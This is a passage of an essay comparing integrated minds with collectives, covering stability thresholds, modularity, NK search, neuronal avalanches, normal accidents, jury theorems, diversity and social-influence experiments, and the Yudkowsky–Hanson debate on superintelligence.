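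May's formula explains the neutral result. Splitting 1,000 species into two separate groups of 500 halves *S*. If the number of links stays the same, the share of possible links within each group doubles, so *SC*, the average number of partners per species, doesn't change. With groups of 250 and 750, species in the larger group have on average a fifth more partners than in the undivided system, so that group needs about ten per cent more damping.

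Putting nearly all links between the groups usually made systems much less stable than modules did. Systems became highly unstable whenever the average effect was clearly positive or negative, but this arrangement could improve stability when the average was near zero and the effects in the two directions of each link tended to have opposite signs.

May's condition implies that removing long-distance links without replacing them makes a system more stable. Grilli and colleagues studied a different change. Modularity alone doesn't guarantee stability, and the removed links may have carried information that the mind needed.

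### Building from stable pieces

A modular system may still be easier to build. Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and human problem-solving, argued for this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts and have to stop work whenever the phone rings. When Tempus stops, his unfinished watch falls apart completely. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit and joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the unit he is working on.

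Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch in 44 of every million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but he succeeds in nine out of ten attempts at an assembly. On average, Tempus adds 2.3 million parts for each watch he finishes and Hora adds about 1,170, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon's rough estimate from the same assumptions was about 4,000 times.

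Simon used the story to explain that complex systems in nature so often consist of parts within parts because those are the ones that had time to evolve. He warned against treating the number as a serious estimate for evolution. The story also does not imply that Hora's watches keep better time, and a tightly integrated design might perform better if someone could finish building it.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the links within each unit are strong and the links between units are weak but not negligible. His example was a building with perfect insulation around the outside, good insulation between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles in each room reach the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to even out. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others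 over a few hours. Over several days, the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the changes.

A large mind could work this way, with each region settling its own state quickly and passing on summaries. This would fit Sandberg's proposal of fast parts under a slow whole. But Simon's example is stable because heat only evens out, so no room can get hotter by warming its neighbour. In a system whose parts can amplify one another, weak coupling between units would delay the spread of a disturbance but might not stop it.

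### Getting stuck

Simon's other example, about search, is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500, because the burglar can solve one dial at a time.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model, from the 1980s, covers the range between the two safes. A system has *N* parts, each in one of two states. Each part has a score between 0 and 1 that depends on its own state and the states of *K* other parts. Kauffman drew a random score for each combination of these states, and the system's value is the average of its parts' scores. A simple search changes one part at a time, keeps each change that raises the value, and stops when no single change would raise it.

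If *K* is 0, the system is like the clicking safe. Each part settles in the better of its two states, so the search always finds the best arrangement, and the average value is about 0.67. If *K* is *N* − 1, changing any part gives every part a new random score. With 100 parts, the best arrangement has a value of about 0.81, but the search stops at the first arrangement that beats its 100 immediate neighbours. There are about 10²⁸ such dead ends, with a typical value of about 0.57. With 1,000 parts, the typical value falls to about 0.53, barely above the 0.5 of an arrangement picked at random.

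These values follow from the definition of the model, and they show why interdependence is both attractive and dangerous. The best possible arrangement is better in the fully interdependent system than in the one with independent parts, but a search that changes one part at a time ends with a worse arrangement in the interdependent system. In Kauffman's simulations, two to four links per part gave slightly better search results than none, and further links made the results worse.

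Getting stuck is a different failure from a disturbance that grows. A fully interdependent system in the NK model can stay as it is, but it can't improve. This result depends on the model's simple search. A system that can change many parts together, or accept a temporary loss, can escape some dead ends. Training a neural network adjusts all its connections at once, so the NK model is a poor guide to training. The model fits better when someone redesigns a working mind one component at a time and all the other components depend on the one that changes.

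### Runaway activity in nerve tissue

Brains offer some evidence of how close to instability a system can be and still work. When one nerve cell fires, it may cause others to fire. The branching ratio is the average number of units that one active unit activates in the next step. According to *Neuronal Avalanches Differ from Wakefulness to Deep Sleep*, activity grows if the ratio is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

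Small differences in the ratio have large effects when it is near 1. At 0.9, one firing leads to about ten firings in total before the chain ends, and at 0.99 it leads to about 100. At 1.1, the average number of active cells after 100 steps would be nearly 14,000, if there were enough cells and nothing else changed. In a real network the ratio must eventually fall, because cells need a short rest after firing and a spreading wave runs out of inactive cells.

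In 2003 the neuroscientists John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz measured how activity spreads in rat cortex. They grew slices of it on a grid of 60 electrodes 0.2 millimetres apart and recorded 70 hours of activity from seven cultures. Activity spread from electrode to electrode in bursts, which they called neuronal avalanches. Most were small, but a few covered nearly the whole grid. A burst ten times as large was about 30 times as rare, which is what the mathematics of branching predicts for a ratio of 1. The ratio they measured directly was also close to 1.

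They then simulated small layered networks with different ratios. Networks with a ratio near 1 transmitted the most information. When the ratio was much lower, signals died out before they reached the last layer. When it was much higher, different inputs tended to set off the same widespread activity, so the output revealed little about the input. This suggests that the cortex works close to the threshold because a lower ratio would lose information.

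The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Sixty electrodes pick up the combined signals of many cells and miss most of the tissue, so an avalanche on the grid isn't a direct record of one cell setting off the next. The result also depends on the length of the time bins researchers use to group activity. In both the rat cultures and recordings from inside human brains, longer bins merged separate events and made large avalanches look more common. In the human recordings, the exponent that describes how quickly large avalanches become rare fell from about 3.1 to 1.3 as the bins grew longer. The rat cultures gave the predicted value of 1.5 when the bins matched the average interval between events. Other processes can also produce similar patterns.

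If the cortex has a ratio near 1, the safest mind is unlikely to also be the best one, though the other parts of a brain needn't all have a ratio near 1.

### Accidents in complex plants

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in some large technical systems where people must stop disturbances themselves. In these systems, failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators cannot quickly understand, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, which leaves operators little time to find out what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

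Adding safety equipment can make such a system less safe. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept this part of Perrow's argument but think he was too pessimistic. They say he considered only redundancy, when engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling.

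Other researchers pointed to organisations that seemed to be exceptions to Perrow's conclusion. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied electricity grid management, air traffic control and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, and reported that these organisations performed complex and dangerous tasks every day with very few errors. Researchers in this field, now known as high-reliability research, attribute that success to practices such as prioritising safety, learning from near misses and keeping backups.

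Dulac and colleagues reply that the examples aren't tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits handovers between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. They also point out that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate compared with many other risky activities. They think the successful organisations support Perrow, who noted that better organisation and technology had loosened the coupling in air traffic control.

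The reply is persuasive about air traffic control, but it exposes a weakness in the theory. Perrow did not quantify coupling or complexity. If every system that proves safe is then judged to have been loosely coupled, no safety record could count against his theory. The theory is more useful as advice to leave time and space between parts than as a prediction of which systems will fail.

A mind could follow that advice only in part, because its regions have to influence one another to be one mind. Air traffic control can keep two aircraft kilometres apart because the aircraft don't need to exchange anything.

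### How far the thresholds apply to minds

Nobody derived any of these results for minds. Allesina and Tang note that their criteria hold for any system of differential equations at rest at an equilibrium. That is very general, but it leaves out most of what a mind does, because a mind that is perceiving or deciding is moving from one state to another. A mind also needs some small disturbances to grow, as support for the winning interpretation does in biased competition. If every disturbance died out at once, a faint sound could never take over a person's attention. A mind needs this growth to stop at the right point, and being on the stable side of a threshold doesn't ensure that.

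The thresholds also measure different things, so a system can meet one and fail another. May's condition does not include delay, and the π/2 limit applies to a single quantity. A mind could keep all its links weak enough to meet May's condition and still oscillate because its corrections came too late. More damping would relax both limits, but it would also make the effect of a signal fade sooner in each part, so the mind would find it harder to sustain a thought.

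Loose coupling protects a collective only while the links between its members are weak or slow. If traders all react to the same price, or AI agents copy one another's errors, a disturbance can grow even though each member keeps its own state.

For these reasons, the mathematics does not give a single degree of integration at which a mind becomes unstable. Weaker links, slower corrections and fewer partners would all make a large mind more stable by making it more like a collective. But fast, strong inhibition in response to excitation can also stabilise a mind, while making it more integrated.

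## What a collective gains from more members and from contact between them

Weak links help to keep a collective stable. Extra members can divide the work, search more possible solutions, and make the group more accurate if their errors cancel out. How much they add depends heavily on how different they are from one another, and contact between them tends to make them more alike.

### Averaging out errors

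The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 how voting can make a group more accurate than its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each member independently has a 60 per cent chance of picking the right one. The majority in a group of 11 is then right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. As the group grows, the figure approaches 100 per cent.

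In a group of 101, the share of right votes is typically within about five percentage points of 60 per cent, so it rarely falls below half. In a group of 11, the typical deviation is about 15 points, so the majority is often wrong. If members are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. If each member were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 would be right about 2 per cent of the time.

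The independence assumption is doubtful because voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Jurors hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can fool most of them. They also share a language, concepts and ways of reasoning.

Suppose that 80 per cent of questions are straightforward, and each member gets those right 70 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent are misleading, and each member gets those right only 20 per cent of the time. A single member is right on 60 per cent of all questions. A group of 11 that decides by majority vote is right on 74 per cent, almost as many as if its votes were independent. But a group of 101 is right on only 80 per cent, compared with 98 per cent if its votes were independent. No larger group does better, because the majority is nearly always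 wrong on the misleading questions.

The entry accepts that larger groups often decide better than smaller ones, but denies that a huge group becomes infallible. Condorcet's theorem can be repaired by treating questions with the same shared causes separately, since votes on such questions are closer to independent. But the repaired theorem also requires members to be right more than half the time on every kind of question, which is unlikely.

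### The effective number of members

For numerical estimates, a formula gives the cost of shared errors. Suppose *N* members estimate a quantity, their errors average zero and all have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two members have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, everyone makes the same error. The average of the estimates then has an error variance of

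σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*

For fully independent members, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of members, which is how many fully independent members would supply as much information:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

As *N* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it:

| Correlation between errors | 10 members | 100 members | 1,000 members | Ceiling |
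|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

So at a correlation of 0.2, a million members are worth no more than five independent ones, although the first few members still help a lot.

The formula is only a rough guide for votes. In the example with misleading questions, the correlation between two members' votes is one sixth, so the ceiling is six independent members. A majority of five to seven independent members would be right about 70 per cent of the time, but the large group is right 80 per cent of the time. The same correlation can arise in several ways, which have different effects on how often a majority is right.

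Copies of one mind reach the ceiling early because they have learned the same things, including the same false beliefs. Chance differences in how each copy works through a problem make some of their errors independent, and the correlation *r* is the share of the error variance that isn't due to chance. If *r* is 0.8, three copies already provide more than 90 per cent of the benefit that any number of copies could. If it is 0.2, reaching 90 per cent takes 36 members. Copies that received the same input and worked without any randomness would have a correlation of 1, so a million of them would be no more accurate than one.

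Giving copies different information or instructions could make their mistakes less correlated, but only the mistakes that depend on what they were given. Researchers have estimated the effective number in teams of AI agents, so the correlation between copies could be estimated too.

A single mind can also benefit from averaging. The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found in 2008 that people's estimates improve when they average two of their own guesses. A mind that answers a question ten times and averages the results does roughly as well as ten copies of it would, though it takes longer. Adding members improves an average more when they are different minds than when they are copies.

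### Searching more possibilities

More members can also make more attempts at a problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being right, 300 attempts include a right answer about 95 per cent of the time. A vote would help much less, because on average only three of the 300 answers would be right, and any wrong answer that four members gave would beat them.

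But the group has to be able to recognise the right answer. It can test a password by trying it, and a computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language. If the group can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, it can only pick at random, and its chance of success is still 1 per cent.

An imperfect check gives a result in between. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and one in a hundred wrong ones. Of the 300 answers, it accepts about three right and three wrong, so about half of the accepted answers are right. More attempts add accepted answers of both kinds but don't change that share. The share would rise to about 91 per cent if the checker accepted only one in a thousand wrong answers. A large collective can therefore have plenty of right answers and still be limited by how well it checks them.

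Adding copies of one mind helps less when the copies share weaknesses. Suppose that each copy has no chance of solving half of the problems in a set and a 2 per cent chance per attempt at each of the others. A single attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time on average, but 300 copies solve only about half of the problems. They would solve about 95 per cent if every problem had a 1 per cent chance per attempt.

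### Dividing the work

Members who divide a job don't need to disagree or make separate attempts at the same thing. A hundred copies of one mind can each read a different hundredth of an archive, and their similarity is a problem only if they all overlook the same things.

*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* describes teams of up to 32 people doing crisis mapping, or plotting reports from a disaster on a map. People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, partly because they chose easier and less productive sub-tasks. But they also collaborated more as teams grew, and the gain from collaboration outweighed the lost effort. The largest teams did better than the same number of people working independently. The result covers one task and fairly small teams, and some problems are hard to divide however many people are available.

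### Does diversity beat ability?

The economist Scott Page popularised an identity that links a group's accuracy to the differences between its members:

(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − average guess)²

The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members' guesses minus the group's diversity, which is the average squared distance of those guesses from their mean. Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 110 and 150. Their average squared error is 900 and their diversity is 875, so the group's squared error is 25. This matches their average guess of 105, which is off by five.

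Adding diversity doesn't necessarily make a group more accurate, even though the identity always holds. If a fifth person guesses 300, diversity rises to 6,784, but the average individual error rises to 8,720 and the group's error rises from 25 to 1,936. A group benefits when its members' guesses are wrong in different directions, but this guess pulls an average that was already too high further above the truth.

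Lu Hong and Page made a stronger claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, each solver improves a solution until they can't see how to improve it further. When one member of a group gets stuck, another continues from the same solution, and the group stops when nobody can improve it.

Hong and Page assumed that no solver always finds the best solution alone, that someone in the pool can improve on any other solution, and that one type of solver is the best on average. If the pool is large enough, its top performers are all copies or near-copies of that best type, so they get stuck at the same solutions. A large enough random group includes someone who can improve on each of those solutions, so the group reaches the best one. In Hong and Page's simulations, solvers searched a ring of 2,000 random values. Random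 groups of ten scored about two points out of 100 higher than groups of the ten best solvers.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised the work in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She argued that the theorem lacked an assumption it needed and was trivial once repaired, because its premises nearly contained its conclusion. She also attributed the random groups' success in the simulation to randomness, and objected to using such abstract results as evidence about social diversity in universities and companies.

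The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that random selection matters because it tends to produce groups with different methods. This answers the objection about randomness but not the others. Thompson seems right that the theorem can't show how often diverse groups do better in practice. For a comparison with copies, however, the supposedly trivial part of the theorem is the useful part, because a team of identical solvers gets stuck wherever one of them would. Even a weaker solver can get the team moving again if it gets stuck in different places.

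The simulation result also depends on the problem. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) replaced the random values with smoother ones, so that nearby solutions had similar values. Groups of the best solvers could then do better than groups of randomly chosen solvers. With random values, doing well on one ring is weak evidence that a solver will do well on another, so the "best" solvers there aren't really experts.

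The relay also rests on the generous assumption that all its members agree on which of two solutions is better, so the group can always recognise progress. A single fast mind that took up different approaches in turn, like the one imagined in *Superintelligence 5*, could run the whole relay alone.

### The intelligence of human groups

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists explain this with a general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. In their first study, a single factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in performance, and it predicted how well a group later did at a more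 complex task.

A group's score on this factor correlated at only about 0.15 with its members' average intelligence and about 0.19 with the intelligence of its smartest member. Scores were higher in groups whose members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the evidence in 2017 and doubted that the factor existed. They found that a general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also argued that some of the correlations could be a statistical artefact. For example, if a few groups made little effort at anything, they would score badly on every task, and scores would correlate across tasks even if groups had no general ability.

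Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues responded in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) by pooling 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor of collective intelligence. How a group worked together predicted this factor better than the skill of its individual members did.

The pooled data make it likely that some small groups are better than others at many tasks for reasons beyond their members' ability. They are much stronger evidence than the original studies, though Woolley worked on both papers. But the participants had an ordinary range of skill, so we can't tell from the data how much a far cleverer member would add. We can also learn little from groups of a few people about groups of thousands, whose members can't take turns to speak.

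### Seeing each other's guesses

If differences between members are valuable, contact could do harm by removing those differences. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), with 144 students in Zurich in twelve groups of twelve. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They sat in separate cubicles, couldn't talk, and earned money only for answers close to the truth.

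Each student answered each question five times. On two questions, they learned nothing about other people's guesses. On two others, they saw the group's average from the previous round, and on the other two they saw everybody's previous guesses. The questions and conditions appeared in random order.

The plain average was a poor way to combine the first guesses because a few students guessed far too high. For the murder question, the true number was 198. The plain average was 838, while the geometric mean, which gives much less weight to very large numbers, was 174. Across all the questions, the geometric mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in 77 per cent of cases, while the plain average was closer in only 21 per cent.

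Lorenz and colleagues found that when students saw other students' guesses, their own converged, but the group's error hardly changed. A range around the middle guess also had to include about one more guess on each side to contain the truth than it did when students guessed without contact. The students nevertheless became more confident.

Page's identity implies that if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall by as much as diversity did. Contact therefore brought the typical student closer to the truth without making the group as a whole more accurate. The students seem to have treated their agreement as evidence, and an observer who did the same would be misled. Someone who wanted only the group's central estimate lost almost nothing.

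The group's error fell slightly in the rounds with contact, especially when students saw the average. This may be peculiar to these questions. Most students guessed too low and the plain average was too high, so moving towards the average brought many of them closer to the truth.

The model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) simulates individuals who draw each other's opinions closer together, and it reproduces the results of an earlier experiment. It implies that whether contact helps or harms depends on how accurate and how varied the opinions are at the start.

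### Dense or sparse networks?

Estimation is a special case because a group can average numbers. If members are designing a machine, the average of two good designs may not work, so they have to share whole designs or parts of them. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this kind of search on NK landscapes, where the value of each part of a solution depends on other parts. When everyone could see everyone else's solution, the group improved quickly but stopped improving early. A group whose members saw only a few neighbours' solutions improved more slowly but ended with better ones.

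Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported the opposite in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). In 256 experiments on the web, groups of 16 people searched for hidden oil fields on a map of a desert. Each player had 15 rounds and could see where three others had searched and what they had found. The networks differed in how many steps information needed to reach the whole group. Groups in the faster networks did better, even though slow networks were supposed to have an advantage on this kind of problem.

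Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, reproduced both results by changing how members copy. They simulated 100 agents working on the same problem for 200 steps. On each step, each agent looked at three of its contacts and considered either the best of their solutions or the most common one. It switched to that solution if it was better than its own. Otherwise, it tried changing one digit of its own solution.

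Barkoczi and Galesic found that sparse networks did better when agents copied the best solution, while dense networks did better when agents copied the most common one. When agents in a dense network copied the best solution, one fairly good solution quickly replaced all the others. A new solution is rare at first, so when agents copy the most common solution, most of them keep searching on their own for longer, and the dense network then helps good solutions spread. On complex problems, copying the most common of three solutions did better than copying the best in every network they tested. On simple problems with a single peak, copying the best was faster.

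Barkoczi and Galesic suggest that Mason and Watts's players behaved more like the second kind of agent, since the players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared. This explanation fits, but they inferred it afterwards from published results and don't know which rules the players followed. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports results that also fit. In 16 data science competitions where people adopted a solution only if it was better than their own, groups whose networks spread information more slowly consistently found better solutions.

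What members exchange may matter as much as whom they copy. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulates 16 agents, each with one of 100 skills, which reveals improvements that other agents can't see. An agent can copy its best contact's solution. It can also collaborate by keeping its own solution and asking its contacts which improvements to it they can see.

When the agents only copied one another, the group's best solution was worse than if they had all worked alone, though the loss was smaller in networks where solutions spread slowly. When they only collaborated, the group found better solutions than its members could find separately, and a fully connected network did best. But without copying, the weaker members kept their poorer solutions, which lowered the average. A little copying closed most of that gap in the long run, and groups could improve both their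 best and average solutions by collaborating first and copying later.

In the model, agents always know which of their skills would help someone else, and asking takes no effort. The economist and the physicist in Sotala and Valpola's example lacked this knowledge, because neither could tell that the other's field held an answer. A dense network would therefore probably give a real group a smaller advantage than it gives the agents in the model.

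Sharing facts also affects a group differently from sharing answers. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, arranged people in networks of 16 and varied the clustering, which is how often a person's contacts were also in contact with each other. Clustering helped the groups gather varied information but reduced the variety of theories they came up with. Members of a group could in principle share their evidence widely and keep their conclusions private for a while.

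### Contact with breaks

The amount of contact can also change over time. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) had people look for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. This is hard because someone who improves a route one small change at a time usually gets stuck on one that isn't the shortest. People worked in groups of three, with 17 rounds per map. Some could see the other two members' latest routes every round, some every third round, and some never.

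| Contact | Trials in which someone found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route more often than groups with constant contact, a difference that was statistically significant once Bernstein and colleagues controlled for factors such as ability and map difficulty. Intermittent contact and no contact did not differ significantly on this measure, but the average route was clearly better with intermittent contact than with none, and about as good as with constant contact. Intermittent contact therefore did best overall, combining the advantages of the other two arrangements.

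Weak members improved by copying. Surprisingly, the member with the best route also improved most after seeing the others' worse routes. Those routes often contained correct stretches that the leader's route lacked, and they contained more of these after the members had spent time apart. When members were in constant contact, their routes were too similar for this to help much.

These findings are consistent with the conflicting results about networks. Contact spreads good solutions and raises the average, but it reduces the number of separate searches. Its value therefore depends on whether the group needs a good average or one excellent solution, how members use each other's solutions, and how much they have explored before seeing them. Bernstein and colleagues don't expect breaks in contact to help with simple problems, where there is little to explore, or with problems so irregular that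 part of one good solution is useless in another.

In a second set of trials, each person could reload their own best route so far with one click. People then tried fewer new routes, and the differences between the groups nearly vanished. They found the shortest route in 39.1 per cent of trials with constant contact, 39.3 per cent with intermittent contact and 38.1 per cent with none. The saved route worked much like constant contact with another person, because people kept returning to a solution they already had. An integrated mind could have the same problem if all its parts always had access to its best idea so far. It might search better if some parts worked for a while without that idea, though this would make it slightly less integrated.

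## Whether a collective can solve what no member can grasp

Averaging and search both rely on members who can reach the right answer or at least recognise it. Some problems may need an idea that no member can form. The dispute is whether enough ordinary minds, well organised and with enough time, could solve any problem that one better mind could solve.

With unlimited time, a group could almost trivially solve problems that none of its members can grasp. It could find any formal proof by writing out every string of symbols in order of length and checking each one. But there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols from an alphabet of 50, so in practice the search would never finish, even for a proof that short.

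A group could also imitate the better mind by hand. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China acting out the nerve cells of a brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a paper on how AI might improve itself, crudely estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second. If eight billion people each did one operation every ten seconds, they would need nearly five months to reproduce one second of a brain's activity. None of them would need to understand the thought they were producing, but someone would first have to give them the design of the better mind.

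Whether a collective can solve what no member can grasp is an interesting question only if time is limited and the members have to find the idea themselves. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can in principle understand anything that any mind can, provided they have enough time and memory. If he is right, a mind can surpass a person's only in speed and memory, and a collective might make up for its members' limits in both. The opposite view is that some ideas are as far beyond people as algebra is beyond a chimpanzee.

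### The case for the better mind

Bostrom's argument for quality superintelligence starts with abilities that most humans have but some minds lack. Chimpanzees lack complex language, and some people with otherwise normal intelligence can't recognise a melody. Modest differences in a brain can therefore remove a whole ability, and Bostrom inferred that there may be useful abilities that all humans lack. This is plausible, but people often work around a missing ability. Someone who can't hear that two melodies are the same can still compare the scores note by note.

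Yudkowsky asked whether a fixed amount of computing power is best used for more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed ones. He ranked better design first and more minds last, with size and speed in between. He reasoned that splitting one processor into ten parts that can exchange only limited messages can never improve its performance and will make it much worse on many problems. The original can match the ten parts by imitating them, but the parts would have to exchange too many messages to imitate the original.

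Yudkowsky guessed from this that ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth of the normal size would probably be no improvement, even though their total brain size would be twice as large. He also guessed that for many problems, making researchers' brains four times larger would help much more than hiring four times as many researchers. He admitted to "considerable handwaving" in a footnote.

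The evidence on size is limited. Humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and six times as much prefrontal cortex, and Yudkowsky thinks they get more than four times the practical benefit from their intelligence. But he attributes most of the difference to better mental algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Among humans, brain size correlates at about 0.3 with measured intelligence, but childhood nutrition could affect both. The processor argument also doesn't account for distance. Larger brains need proportionally more white matter to connect their parts.

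### The case for the collective

Yudkowsky's main opponent was the economist Robin Hanson, who debated him publicly from 2008. Hanson imagined a future economy of software copies of human brains, and estimated its growth from past economic growth. Yudkowsky objected that this left out larger, faster and better-designed minds. Hanson replied to a draft of the paper, pointing out that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean considering it negligible. On this point they disagreed more about whether anyone could estimate what a better mind could do than about what it could do.

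Hanson himself gives a single outstanding mind a smaller role in progress. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage from Hanson's book that gives fifteen reasons to doubt that one AI system could quickly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson compares brains with cities and ecosystems, where having many capable parts matters more than the overall design. He also holds that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses, and that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. The passage lists assertions with references, but Muehlhauser agreed with a commenter who found that the references support the assertions much less strongly than the wording suggests.

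Yudkowsky argues that the quality of minds matters more than their number, because no number of chimpanzees can match a human. Hanson argues that humans gained their advantage over chimpanzees by accumulating knowledge, and that a modest difference in brains could have started this process.

In a simple model, each generation passes on a fraction *f* of what it knows and adds a fixed amount *a* of new knowledge. The total levels off at *a*/(1 − *f*). This limit is 2*a* when *f* is 0.5, 10*a* when it is 0.9, and 100*a* when it is 0.99. When *f* is 1, there is no limit. A small improvement in learning from others can therefore greatly increase what a population eventually knows.

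The model fits Hanson's explanation, but it also makes the individual brain decisive. Adding more chimpanzees might raise *a*, but it wouldn't make each chimpanzee better at learning what the others know. A collective can accumulate knowledge only if its members are good enough at learning it. Humans have passed that threshold for the knowledge they have so far, but we can't infer from this whether there is a higher threshold they haven't passed.

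Richard Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) applies Hanson's kind of explanation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. He argues that the danger to chimpanzees came from millions of humans whose culture evolved, not from one clever human. A developer that trained only one AGI would still have strong reasons to copy it and let the copies share what they learned. Ngo therefore expects that people will have to deal with a "collective AGI", whose members are each generally intelligent and can change roles.

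Ngo nevertheless concedes that a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. The parts of one brain developed together and fit each other closely. A collective is more flexible, because its members can change their procedures far more easily than a person can rewire a brain. A commenter replied that many of the reasons brains are hard to change don't apply to AI. If engineers can redesign an AI's internal structure as easily as a firm reorganises its departments, the collective loses much of this advantage.

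Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further than Ngo and say that the vision of a single titanic mind is almost certainly wrong. They claim that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new social unit rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then coordinated people for longer than a lifetime. In their example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They expect AI agents to work similarly. An agent with a hard problem would create a group of agents to discuss it, and a member could create another group for a sub-problem.

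The example of the scribe shows that a system can do something its members don't understand, but not that a single mind couldn't have done the same. We also can't settle the comparison from history, because nobody has ever had the option of using a much more powerful single mind instead. As Yudkowsky noted, we can't hire a researcher with three times the normal brain volume. Evans and colleagues also cite the finding that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, but the theory behind it links larger groups to larger brains in each individual, which supports the opposing view.

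They also mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of intelligence on the scale of a society. *Superminds Test* (2026) found that the network did no better than individual leading models on complex reasoning and often failed even trivial coordination tasks. Most posts received no reply, so this result is better evidence of the lack of interaction on Moltbook than of what a well-organised society of agents could do.

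### Long chains and many facts at once

A problem could defeat a collective if it requires a long chain of steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a job takes *W* hours of work and its longest chain takes *D* hours. Then *n* workers need at least *W*/*n* hours or *D* hours, whichever is longer. If *W* is 100,000 and *D* is 2,000, 50 workers could in the best case finish in about 2,000 hours, and 50,000 workers would be no faster.

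One mind running at ten times normal speed would take 10,000 hours to do the same job, so the 50 workers would finish first. The fast mind would beat any number of ordinary workers only if the chain made up more than a tenth of the total work.

Natural selection tests many mutations at once, and Yudkowsky uses it to show that steps that must happen in order limit even a highly parallel process. A mutation that is useful only in animals that already have another mutation can't spread until that other one is common. A mutation with an advantage *s* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*. With a 3 per cent advantage and a population of 100,000, that is about 768 generations, so three mutations that each depend on the last take about 2,300. In a population of ten million, each mutation would take longer to spread, about 1,075 generations, although useful mutations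 would arise more often.

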